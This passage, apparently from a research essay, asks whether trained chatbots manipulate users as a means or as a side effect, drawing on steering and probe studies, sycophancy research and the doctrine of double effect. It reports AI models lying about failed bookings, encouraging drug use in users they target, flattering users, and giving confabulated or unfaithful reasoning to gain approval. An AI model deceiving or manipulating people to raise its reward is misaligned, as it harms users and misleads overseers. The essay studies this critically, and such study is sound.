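The method is imprecise, because answers about the user's other characteristics also changed in 37 per cent of cases on average. Making the user seem worried might therefore also make them seem less educated or more trusting, and any of these changes could alter the wording. Changes made inside the model can thus have the same problem as a sentence that changes more than the outcome.

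A result from Holmov and colleagues also casts doubt on tests that use sentences. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read activations, on prompts that stated a fact about the user outright. For Llama, these probes scored 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Telling chatbot 1 that a user is worried may therefore put it in a different state than if the worry emerged over several messages.

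Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, trained probes for a model's assumptions about its users, such as "the user is seeking validation", and used them to steer two Llama models. Strengthening assumptions of this kind made the models more likely to validate what users said. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made replies vaguer, though the researchers had expected it to reduce sycophancy. They warn that the steering might work through an unidentified internal cause, or by changing linguistic features that accompany the assumption.

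*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a stricter check. The researchers trained models to keep a written record of a simple system's state as it changed according to a known rule. They then edited the internal representation of one recorded state without changing the written record. The models applied the next operation to the edited state, and when the operation was changed, their answers changed to match. This shows that the edit altered something the models computed with, rather than just pushing them towards one answer.

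A tester could adapt this to chatbot 1 by making the user seem worried and then checking several consequences. For example, the chatbot should predict that the user will book an appointment, unless the tester has also said that none are left. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) offers another way to locate such a representation. It swaps activations between paired stories to find out how a model tracks what a character believes.

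The edit also has to suit the point in the conversation where it is applied. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports an edit that made a model more likely to treat a set of questions as factual with no earlier conversation. After a long conversation about chakras, the same edit had the opposite effect.

### When an edit changes nothing

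The user's apparent belief could have been a reason for the wording even if editing that belief made no difference. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show why in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They studied gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and inspect, in a small text-based maze where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

Okcu and colleagues could use activations near the end of the model's reasoning to predict fairly well how decided it was about its next move. But adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing a small part of the activations with the corresponding part from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing the full activations over the last 12 tokens (words or parts of words) produced it in 20.8 per cent of cases.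 The researchers stress that these failures do not show that the model made no use of the information. They tested only certain layers and types of edit, and activations that indicate how decided a model is may not indicate which move it favours.

They also measured how well the model's moves fitted its apparent beliefs. They used probes to estimate where the model represented itself as being, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The *belief-action gap* for a move a is then

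max over b of E[V(b)] − E[V(a)],

where V is the inferred value of the position a move leads to, and the average is over the places where the model might be. The gap is zero if the move is the best one given those beliefs. It averaged 0.467 before the model had reasoned and 0.268 afterwards. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to move into it.

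These values are rough, because the inferred preferences correctly predicted only 45.2 per cent of new moves after reasoning. But a model that fails to act on its own information is not robustly optimal, so it does not meet the theorem's first condition. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found a similar gap in conversation, where six models clearly represented a sender's intent but some did not reliably act on it. Chatbot 1 might likewise represent a user as already worried and keep using alarming wording, even if bookings were its only objective.

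### Reading the stated reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it seems a more direct way to learn their reasons. In the "monkey" game, GPT-4 wrote that it first needed the user to say "monkey", and its messages fitted that plan. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider an explicit statement of intent to deceive fairly clear evidence in current models. They warn against treating its absence as evidence of honesty, because a model can deceive without writing down its intention.

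What a model writes can affect what it does. In the maze, Okcu and colleagues replaced the reasoning for one decision with part of the reasoning for another. The model then gave the other decision's move a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67, and its own original move only 0.13 to 0.17. They also inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. If the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the second choice. At 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6 per cent of cases, so any test that adds a sentence to a prompt needs a baseline like this.

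Such insertions have to read naturally. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that models often ignored or quickly overwrote sentences that did not fit their reasoning. Alternative sentences generated by the model itself had a larger and more predictable effect.

The written reasons can also come after the decision. Okcu and colleagues found 753 decisions where the model explicitly committed to a move in its reasoning. In almost all of them, its preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. A developer who read a sentence like "I'll use strong wording so that the user takes this seriously" therefore could not assume that the choice was still open when the model wrote it.

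Asking a model for its reasons afterwards is even riskier. Shkolnikov told the two models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run was identical up to that point, yet the models' later answers were spread over all ten options, so no choice could have existed yet. Once an answer had appeared in the conversation, the models gave explanations that fitted it. A chatbot asked why it alarmed someone could construct a plausible reason in the same way.

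In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers overwrote models' internal representation of what a user had requested, without changing the prompt. The models' reasoning then confidently misreported the request. The models were fairly small and open-weight, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

Training can improve such reports. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) compared answers that models gave with and without a user's suggestion, to measure whether the suggestion had made a difference. Models not trained for this task did not report the difference accurately. The CREDIT method, which uses a model's own earlier answers to label its training examples, improved the reports and left the answers largely unchanged. A developer could do the same for the health chatbots by training them to predict how they would have replied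 to a user who was already worried. The reports would then depend on a behavioural test and have the same weaknesses.

Changes in stated reasoning don't reliably indicate changes in behaviour, either. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested various prompts on models bidding in simulated auctions. Once a model had stated a plan, its language predicted the direction of its bid, but the prompts that changed the models' language did not change their bids to match. If a new instruction removed all mention of worry from chatbot 1's reasoning, the developer would still have to check whether the chatbot had stopped making people worry.

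### What a positive or negative result would license

Suppose that, across many phrasings, chatbot 1 drops its alarming wording when the user is already worried but not when the user is anxious about a job interview. Suppose also that editing its representation of the user's belief has the same effect, while equally large edits to other characteristics do not. The developer could then reasonably conclude that, in conversations like these, the chatbot uses the wording partly because the user is not yet worried. That would be good evidence that the worry is a means to some further end. To find out whether that end is a booking, the developer would also have to test whether the chatbot drops the wording when the booking is guaranteed. Even that test would not show whether the aim came from the reward, the prompt or a goal learned in training.

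If the wording does not change, the worry may be a side effect. But the wording may also stay the same because the chatbot has a fixed habit, faces a tie between wordings, has a second sufficient reason or ignores the added sentence. This result is much more informative if the same chatbot does respond to another guarantee. When chatbot 2 drops the alarming wording for users who have already given a good rating, but keeps it for users who are already worried, a fixed habit can't explain both results.

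A developer could also check the test on a copy of the chatbot trained to earn bookings by worrying people. If the test failed to detect that this copy intends to cause worry, a negative result on another model would be weak evidence that the model has no such intention. But the copy might have learned to write worrying messages only as a reflex, in which case the test would be right to find no intention. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda see the same difficulty with models that researchers train to deceive, and argue that the field still lacks examples whose intentions are known with enough confidence to calibrate a detector.

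## Whose objective counts when a system is produced by training?

Every causal definition of a means starts from one objective, but a trained system has at least four candidates: the reward or loss that shaped it, the goal in its prompt, whatever goal the model learned, and its developers' aim for the product. Even a perfect test of what a chatbot is pursuing would not show whether that objective is the right one for judging its influence.

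Suppose a clinic's developers want people with dangerous symptoms to see a doctor. They train a chatbot to increase bookings, and it comes to favour alarming wording for its own sake. The clinic then adds a prompt that tells the chatbot to earn good ratings. As in the health example, worry leads users to book but has no effect on their ratings.

| Candidate | What it is here | Is users' worry a means? |
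|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | bookings | yes |
| Goal in the prompt | good ratings | no |
| Goal the model learned | alarming wording | no |
| Developers' aim | treatment for people with dangerous symptoms | only if the user's symptom is dangerous |

The wording, the users and the number of worried people are the same in every row.

### One program, two utility nodes

The choice is difficult even for the simple program in Carey's example, which Carey credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The program uses *Q-learning* and picks the action it estimates will earn the most reward.

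For instance, a recommender of this kind might show a calm user either a neutral video or an infuriating one. Calm users click on the next post with probability 0.2 and angry users with probability 0.6. After enough trials, the program's estimated probability of a click on the next post is 0.2 after the neutral video and 0.6 after the infuriating one, so it shows the infuriating one.

If the utility node is the click, the user's anger is a means, because showing the same infuriating video while keeping the user calm would lower the average from 0.6 to 0.2. With the same program, video and user, the anger is a side effect if the utility node is the estimate. The program calculates the estimate from the present state and the action before the user reacts, so keeping the user calm would leave it at 0.6.

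However, the estimate is 0.6 only because earlier users became angry and clicked. If someone had kept users calm throughout training, the estimate would have settled at 0.2 and the program would not have favored the infuriating video. The second diagram makes the anger a side effect by leaving out the training that produced the estimate.

Carey considers modelling the estimator as a second agent whose goal is accuracy, but this does not change which variables can have an instrumental control incentive. Carey also hopes that more basic assumptions about which causal mechanisms are independent could determine which variables are decisions. The answer would still depend on which variables the modeller treats as mechanisms, and Carey leaves the problem to further research.

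### A short-sighted learner inside a selection process

Two objectives can also shape one system at once. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners that optimize only their current score but belong to a population under selection. In *population-based training*, many learners train in parallel, and at regular intervals copies of the best-performing fifth replace the worst-performing fifth.

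The researchers first tried this on a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. Since these agents tried to maximise only the current round's reward, they should have defected, and without selection they almost always did. With large populations and frequent selection, they often cooperated, even though the reward was the same.

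Selection can have this effect because it evaluates learners over a longer period than the learners take into account. Krueger and colleagues also found that the effect can arise without selection. An agent that usually repeats its last move tends to cooperate just after cooperating, when its reward is already higher, so the learning process can credit the current move with an increase that the earlier one caused. For this reason, Q-learning agents that ignored future rewards learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. This result required carefully chosen starting conditions, without which the agents always learned to defect.

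The researchers then used the simulated news service that Farquhar and colleagues later adapted, where recommendations change both what users like and how often they visit. In the original version, each recommender's network learned to predict which type of article a user would choose. They ran 20 trials with selection for accuracy every 10 steps, and 20 matched trials without it.

With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, their users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the service. Accurate recommenders might change their users more even without selection, so it is more informative to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. In that comparison, those under selection had changed their users more when accuracy was above 60 per cent and less when it was below.

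Krueger and colleagues built the drift in users' interests into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can increase it. Whether the drift was a means depends on which process supplies the objective. Training adjusts each network to reduce the error in its current prediction. The user's interests change only after that prediction, so the change cannot be a means of reducing the error. But the selection process measures accuracy at the end of each interval, and a network can score well by making its users easier to predict.

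Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the advantage by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that any change a learner made benefited the next learner in that copy. This worked well in the game, except in some small populations under frequent selection, but it did not noticeably reduce the drift in the news service. The researchers think the method suited the news service poorly because users in different copies become less alike and then need different recommendations.

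### Training on approval

Language models raise the same question when developers train them on users' approval. In an early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned several kinds of harmful influence, which did not all raise its reward in the same way.

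- As a booking assistant, it had a tool that failed, and users gave low ratings if it admitted the failure. It learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. The false belief raised the rating, so relative to the reward it was a means.
- As an adviser, it talked to users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, users who tried it had a good experience and could then rate later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks. Here the user's harmful behaviour was itself a means.
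- As a therapist, it talked to users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and who gave good ratings for encouragement. It learned to encourage them. The user rated a single reply, before doing anything, so pleasing the user was a means but any later drug use would have been a side effect.

Even when only 2 per cent of the therapist's users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and behave properly with everyone else. The researchers tried removing from the training data conversations that another language model judged harmful. The booking assistant then stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

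When Williams and colleagues let the model reason in writing before it replied as a therapist, it almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being, although its training had rewarded only the user's approval. They did not conclude from this that the model wanted to help users, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply. The experiment used no real users, and they called the therapist set-up unrealistic.

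Something similar happened in April 2025 with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. An update to GPT-4o made it noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, partly because the small group of users who had tried it liked it. It began to withdraw the update within days.

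That trial with users was also a form of selection, carried out by a company rather than an algorithm. Pleasing people was a means to better ratings, but it was a fault relative to OpenAI's aims, since its specification for its models discourages sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that qualities such as trying to be supportive can have "unintended side effects". That reasonably describes what the company wanted, but it doesn't settle how the behaviour came to be rewarded.

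Later studies confirm that people often approve of replies that may be bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. If ratings were the objective, greater trust could well be a means to it, but it is not obvious how leaving the conflict unrepaired would improve a rating.

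In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a related pattern in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, checking them for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The researchers mostly could not observe whether any distortion followed, and people who submit ratings may not be typical. Still, a developer who trained on such ratings would risk reinforcing replies with this potential.

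Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how far such training should change a behaviour. Let g be 1 if a reply has some feature and 0 if not, let r be the reply's reward, and let β measure how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. In an idealised version of training,

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)],

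where the covariance and the average on the right describe the model's replies before this training. The feature becomes more common if it tends to occur in replies with a high value of e^(βr), and less common if the reverse is true.

The formula gives the same result for both health chatbots. Suppose each used the alarming wording in half of its replies before training, and let r be the average points a wording earns, 0.6 for the alarming wording and 0.2 for the other. With β = 5, the share of alarming replies rises from 50 to about 88 per cent, whether the points are for bookings or for ratings. The formula has no term for what the model represents or predicts about its users.

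Approval does not always favour sycophancy, however. For each of many prompts, Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score 64 replies that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When they had a model generate several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the rest.

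Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because the rater shares the mistake. In both cases the reply earns approval by matching a belief that somebody already holds. If the reply also makes the user more confident in that belief, the extra confidence may add nothing to the reward. Some of the harm from sycophancy could therefore be a side effect even when the reward is the objective.

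### Influence that training selected but the model does not plan

An influence is *selected but not planned* if training reinforced a behaviour because that influence raised the reward, but the model does not choose the behaviour in order to have the influence. Chatbot 1 would be an example if it had learned only the rule "when someone mentions a symptom, use alarming wording".

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, explains how training can produce such a rule. It describes an AI's decisions as the result of many patterns, each of which gains or loses influence according to the behaviour it causes. Some patterns are *motivations*, which lead the AI to choose actions because they are predicted to bring about a certain result. Others are rote, like a robot's tendency to grab any rubbish it sees. Reinforcement learning strengthens both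 kinds if the resulting actions earn reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, notes that this model omits some of the more concrete ways motivations can arise.

There is a good case for calling chatbot 1's influence a means even if its rule is rote, because training favoured the rule for the extra bookings that worried users made. If a nurse had calmed every user during training, the alarming wording would have brought in no extra bookings and training would not have favoured it. Biologists similarly explain a moth's eyespots by the birds they scare off, without supposing that the moth plans to scare them. Klenk's account of manipulation requires an aim, and on this view selection could supply it.

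This historical test still separates the two chatbots. Training also strengthens chatbot 2's alarming wording, and worry increases with it, but calming users during training would not have changed the ratings, so the worry did not contribute to what training selected. Evidence that training made a behaviour more common is therefore not enough to show that any particular effect of the behaviour was a means. The formula from Shapira and colleagues cannot show this either, because it depends on which features occur together with reward, not on what causes the reward.

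The case against is that nothing in the chatbot acts in order to worry anyone. A chatbot that follows a rote rule has no intention under Ward and colleagues' behavioural test. On Ashton's account, its influence is accidental because it does not foresee the worry. The training process responded to the bookings, but it had no beliefs about users and is no longer running when the chatbot talks to them.

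The two kinds of chatbot would also behave differently if users got used to the alarming wording and stopped worrying. A chatbot that planned to worry them would look for another way to do it, whereas one with a rote rule would carry on as before until further training changed it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system adapts its behaviour to maintain its influence on a person, this is evidence that the behaviour results from planning.

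Rote rules may also become less common as training becomes more varied. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that narrow rules do badly in unfamiliar situations, so training on many kinds of task should favour patterns that pursue reward or something closely tied to it. It adds that real training may not be varied enough for this.

The historical answer seems more useful to a developer deciding how to retrain chatbot 1. From it, the developer can predict that more training on bookings will bring the worry back, and that a path-specific objective would remove the pressure. But it is a poor guide to what the chatbot will do in new situations, and it does not justify saying that the chatbot intended to worry people. An investigator who calls the influence a means should therefore say whether this refers to the training or to the model.

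### Manipulation copied from human text

A language model can learn manipulative language without being rewarded for influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that models trained on internet text seem to pick up manipulative ways of writing from it. During this training, a model's score depends on how well it predicts the next word of existing text, so readers' reactions cannot affect it. If chatbot 1 had learned its alarming wording only in this way, the worry it caused would not be a means even in the historical sense. The copywriter whose advertisement the model learned to imitate may have used worry as a means, but the model could reproduce the style without that purpose.

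Carroll and colleagues argue that investigators need to examine the whole training set-up, including the data, not just the objective. They still expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice.

Many chatbots learn first from human text and then from some form of approval, and the two sources can combine. In the idealised formula, training on reward can only amplify what the earlier model already does at least occasionally. If chatbot 1 had used the alarming wording in 1 per cent of its replies beforehand, the same training would raise that share to about 7 per cent, and if it had never used the wording, the share would stay at zero. Williams and colleagues found that the model in their experiment already agreed strongly with users' political opinions before training on their feedback, and agreed more strongly afterwards.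 They noted in 2024 that it was still unclear how much sycophancy came from reinforcement learning and how much from the original text.

A developer who has kept earlier versions of a chatbot can at least measure how training changed it. If alarming replies rose from 50 to 88 per cent during training on bookings, and nothing else in the training changed, the reward for bookings explains the 38-point increase. Only that increase is evidence that the worry was a means in the historical sense, because the chatbot was already writing alarming replies 50 per cent of the time before bookings were rewarded.

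## Does the doctrine of double effect suit trained systems?

If a developer establishes that chatbot 1 uses worry as a means and chatbot 2 causes it only as a side effect, that does not settle whether chatbot 1's influence is worse. The most familiar reason for thinking it is worse is the *doctrine of double effect*. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm as a means to the same good would be wrong. Philosophers usually credit Thomas Aquinas with introducing it in his discussion of killing in self-defence.

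### The conditions and the two bombers

The standard example compares two wartime pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing the raid will also kill civilians nearby. Under the doctrine, the tactical raid may be permissible and the terror raid is not, even if both are equally certain to kill the same number of people.

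The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives four conditions that Joseph Mangan formulated in 1949. A person may perform an action with a good and a bad effect if:

1. the action in itself is good or at least indifferent;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
4. there is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

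Some versions of the doctrine also require the person to try to minimise the harm. Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it.

The causal definitions of intent borrow the doctrine's conditions about intention and means, but have no equivalent of proportion or the duty to minimise harm, so a harm that is not a means can still be impermissible. For example, a doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could not defend it by saying that the death was only a side effect.

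In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) describes merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous, and unemployed gravediggers who distribute the same oil to create orders for graves. Only the gravediggers intend the deaths, but Foot regards both groups as murderers, because earning a living does not justify causing deaths, whether the deaths are intended or only foreseen.

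Chatbot 2 is in much the same position as the merchants. Its users' worry is a side effect, but good ratings are a weak reason to frighten 40 people in every 100. If it could use the friendly wording, it would also fail Walzer's requirement, because that wording would frighten none of them and lower its average only from 0.6 points to 0.59.

Harm used as a means is not always wrong, either. Surgeons amputate limbs to save lives, and a dentist may have to hurt a patient to find the problem tooth. Ashton notes in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* that the harm from a risky operation could be classed as directly or obliquely intended, and that the surgeon would not be culpable in either case.

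### Does intention bear on the act or on the agent?

Foot explains the doctrine's appeal with two cases. In one, a mob will kill five hostages unless a judge frames an innocent man and has him executed. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can steer from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Each choice kills one person and saves five, but most people would let the driver steer and be appalled by the judge. The doctrine explains the difference, because only the judge needs the one person's death in order to save the five.

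Foot had once found such arguments conclusive, but in the essay she rejects them and instead distinguishes injuring people from failing to help them. The driver must injure either five people or one, whereas the judge would injure one person to help five, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help. To separate the two explanations, Foot imagines a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but making it will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom nobody can move. The death would be a side effect, but making the gas still seems wrong. By this reasoning, if worrying users needlessly is an injury, chatbot 2 has no better excuse than chatbot 1.

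Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends a broadly Kantian version of the doctrine. He argues that using people in a way that harms them involves an offensive presumption that they are available for one's purposes. This describes something many people would dislike about chatbot 1, which profits from its users' fear. Chatbot 2 also profits from its users' reactions, but it does not depend on their fear.

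Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon hold that intentions bear on how to judge the agent, not on whether the act is permissible. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether it is permissible to bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. It would be very odd to reply that this depends on what the pilot would intend, since the pilot needs to think about the factory, the hospital and the war. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon distinguishes which considerations count for or against an act from how well someone took them into account, and intentions mainly help to assess the latter.

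Jonathan Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, his 1980 Tanner Lectures, takes a similar view and also examines how the bombers' states of mind differ. He asks whether each would have been less likely to go ahead if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on what else changes along with that belief:

- If nothing else changes, both go ahead, since the terror bomber still expects the raid to lower morale.
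- If everything that the belief implies about causes and effects changes too, both call off the raid. The tactical bomber infers that if nobody dies, the bombs must have missed the factory.
- If only the *effects* of the deaths change, the terror bomber calls off the raid and the tactical bomber goes ahead.

Only the last version separates them. It matches an intervention in a causal model, which changes a variable's effects but not its causes. Bennett accepts that the difference is real but cannot see why it should matter morally. Causal models make the difference precise, but they don't explain why it should matter morally either.

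### What intending a means involves

Michael Bratman's version of the example adds detail about planning. In a passage from *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* that Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces, Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant next to a school. He has worried a lot about the children, but has concluded that destroying the plant matters more. Bratman is mainly interested in the psychology behind the distinction, not the moral principle.

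On Bratman's account, an intention shapes a person's later reasoning and conduct in three ways. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for instance by choosing the bombs and the time of day. He also has to rule out plans that conflict with killing them, such as a troop movement that would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school. And he has to keep track of whether he is succeeding and try again if the bombs miss. Strategic Bomber does all this to destroy the plant, but not to kill the children. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, similarly says that a person has to fill in a sketchy plan, keep it compatible with other plans and abandon it only for a special reason.

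These are useful signs to look for in a conversation. A chatbot that intended to worry a user would pick details likely to frighten that particular person. It would avoid messages that might reassure them, even otherwise useful ones. If the user stayed calm, it would try something else. Chatbot 2 would make similar adjustments to get a good rating, but would not change its approach if the user was calm but impressed.

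A trained system, however, can show one of these signs without the others. A chatbot could learn the fixed rule "if the user still seems calm, add a stronger warning". It would persist as Terror Bomber does, without having worked out how to worry anyone and without avoiding messages that happened to be reassuring. Persistence alone is therefore weaker evidence of planning than all three signs together.

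### The bomber who needs only apparent deaths

Bennett also argued that the terror bomber does not strictly need anyone to die. As Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) recount the argument in *Quinn on Double Effect*, the bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war ends. If they came back to life afterwards, the plan would have worked just as well. The bomber could therefore claim that the actual deaths were a side effect.

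Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*. In Foot's example, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a flooding cave, trapping a party of explorers inside. They blow him up with dynamite, then claim they wanted only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. Foot thinks supporters of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to say how close a harm must be to the means before it counts as part of it. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that the doctrine would become "limitlessly permissive" if only what is strictly necessary counted as part of the means.

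The same problem affects causal definitions, because the modeller chooses the variables. Suppose a chatbot that is rewarded for good ratings tells a user that a poor business plan is excellent. The user believes it, feels pleased and gives a good rating. The chatbot needs the user to be pleased, but whether it also needs the user to be deceived depends on how the modeller draws the situation, and there are at least four ways to draw it.

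| How the modeller draws it | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Praise causes belief, belief causes pleasure, pleasure causes the rating | The belief is a means |
| Praise causes pleasure and belief separately, and only pleasure causes the rating | The belief is a side effect |
| Praise causes one combined variable, "pleased and convinced", which causes the rating | The belief is part of the means |
| As in the first row, with an extra variable, "mistaken", which depends on the belief and on the quality of the plan | The belief is a means, but the mistake is a side effect |

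An experiment could decide between the first two diagrams. Suppose a friend convinced the user that the plan was poor just before the user rated the conversation. The rating would drop if the first diagram is correct and stay the same if the second is. Either result is plausible, since some people enjoy compliments they do not believe. The combined variable in the third row hides the difference between these two cases.

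The fourth diagram reproduces Bennett's argument. The chatbot's rating depends on the user thinking that the plan is excellent, but not on the user being wrong, since a user whose plan was excellent would be just as pleased. No arrow leads from "mistaken" to the rating, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the mistake and no intent to cause it. On this basis, the chatbot could mislead thousands of people without intending any of them to be mistaken.

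Deception can reasonably be defined without requiring the deceiver to intend that the belief be false. Carroll and colleagues report broad agreement that a deceiver intends to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Most human liars would be happy for their claims to turn out true, so the same standard seems fair for a chatbot that praises a plan it represents as poor. This solution is harder to extend to other harms. If a chatbot needs people to return every day, someone still has to decide whether their dependence on it is part of the means or a separate result.

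Quinn tried to avoid the problem by redefining the worse kind of agency, which he called *direct*. An agent is direct when it deliberately involves people in something to further a purpose through their involvement, and they suffer harm at least partly as a result. The harm itself need not be useful. The terror bomber is a direct agent even if the plan only requires people to appear dead. The flattering chatbot is also a direct agent if the user loses money on the plan, however finely the modeller divides the user's reaction.

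Fischer and colleagues argue that the problem of closeness returns for Quinn's definition. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library without Sam there, so he makes up a story about music at a coffeehouse. Sam drives there and dies in a collision with a drunk driver. Jack meets Quinn's definition, although he is hardly the kind of agent the doctrine condemns. Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the specific aspect of Sam's involvement that was useful, his absence from the library. But this would also excuse the terror bomber, because the useful aspect of the bombing was that the civilians seemed dead.

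Chatbot 2 creates the same dilemma. It earns ratings by drawing users into a vivid exchange that also worries them. If that link between the ratings and the worry is enough for direct agency, Quinn's version no longer separates the two health chatbots. If the harm must come from the exact feature that earned the points, chatbot 2 is an indirect agent, but by the same reasoning the flattering chatbot would be one too.

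An AI system may also divide up the world differently from humans, which adds a further complication. Carroll and colleagues call an account of what exists an *ontology*, and point out that even human ontologies have changed after major scientific discoveries. Translating a system's ontology into a human one could be computationally infeasible or even impossible. Some evidence from games is encouraging. Researchers found activity in agents trained to play capture-the-flag that corresponded to the flag's status, and signs that language models trained on records of a board game represented the board.

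The right level of detail in a model depends partly on whether an investigator wants to describe the flattering chatbot's reasons or predict what an intervention on its users would do. If the chatbot represented users' pleasure and conviction as a single thing, an investigator describing its reasons would have to use one combined variable. An investigator predicting the effects of an intervention should keep the two separate, since a friend's advice can change one without the other.

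### How people and programs apply the distinction

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, studied how people infer intentions from actions. Their model of an observer starts with assumptions about what people tend to value and infers which values and intentions would explain the action.

They tested the model on 100 participants, using 11 versions of a trolley problem in which a man called Hank diverts the trolley onto a side track. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. Participants judged whether the action was permissible and whether Hank had acted in order to kill whoever was on the side track. They most often inferred that Hank intended to kill when diverting the trolley saved no more people than it killed, or when it killed his brother.

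A weighted combination of inferred intention (0.8) and net lives saved (0.2) best accounted for the permissibility judgements. Overall, the model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the participants' average answers. The model had five adjustable parameters, but a version with three still reached 0.95.

These judgements rely on the assumption that few people want strangers dead. Observers know much less about a chatbot's likely goals. If someone thinks a health chatbot is equally likely to be rewarded for bookings or for ratings, seeing the alarming wording won't help them tell which, because both kinds of chatbot use it.

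Moral disapproval can also distort judgements of intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who diverts a trolley to spare a rare wildflower and kills a worker on the other track. Many people would say that this person intended the death, but would not say so of someone who diverted the trolley to save five people, although the death is no more useful in one case than in the other. Joshua Knobe found that people generally tend to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it. A judgement that someone intended a harm may therefore result from thinking the action wrong, in which case it can't be the reason for thinking so.

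Language models can acquire this bias in training. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) measured it in models including Gemma, Llama and Mistral. Before fine-tuning, their intentionality ratings for harmful and beneficial side effects largely overlapped. Fine-tuning significantly increased the gap in every model tested. Human participants' intentionality ratings averaged 7.62 for harmful side effects and 4.47 for beneficial ones. Developers who use one model to judge whether another's influence was intentional should therefore check that the judge is not simply reacting to the harm. Causal definitions avoid this bias because their formulas do not depend on whether an effect is good or bad.

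Other researchers have written the doctrine itself as a program. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, used a logic with operators for belief, intention and obligation, and had a theorem prover check four conditions:

- the action is not forbidden;
- its net benefit over a chosen period exceeds a threshold;
- the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones;
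- no bad effect is a means to a good one.

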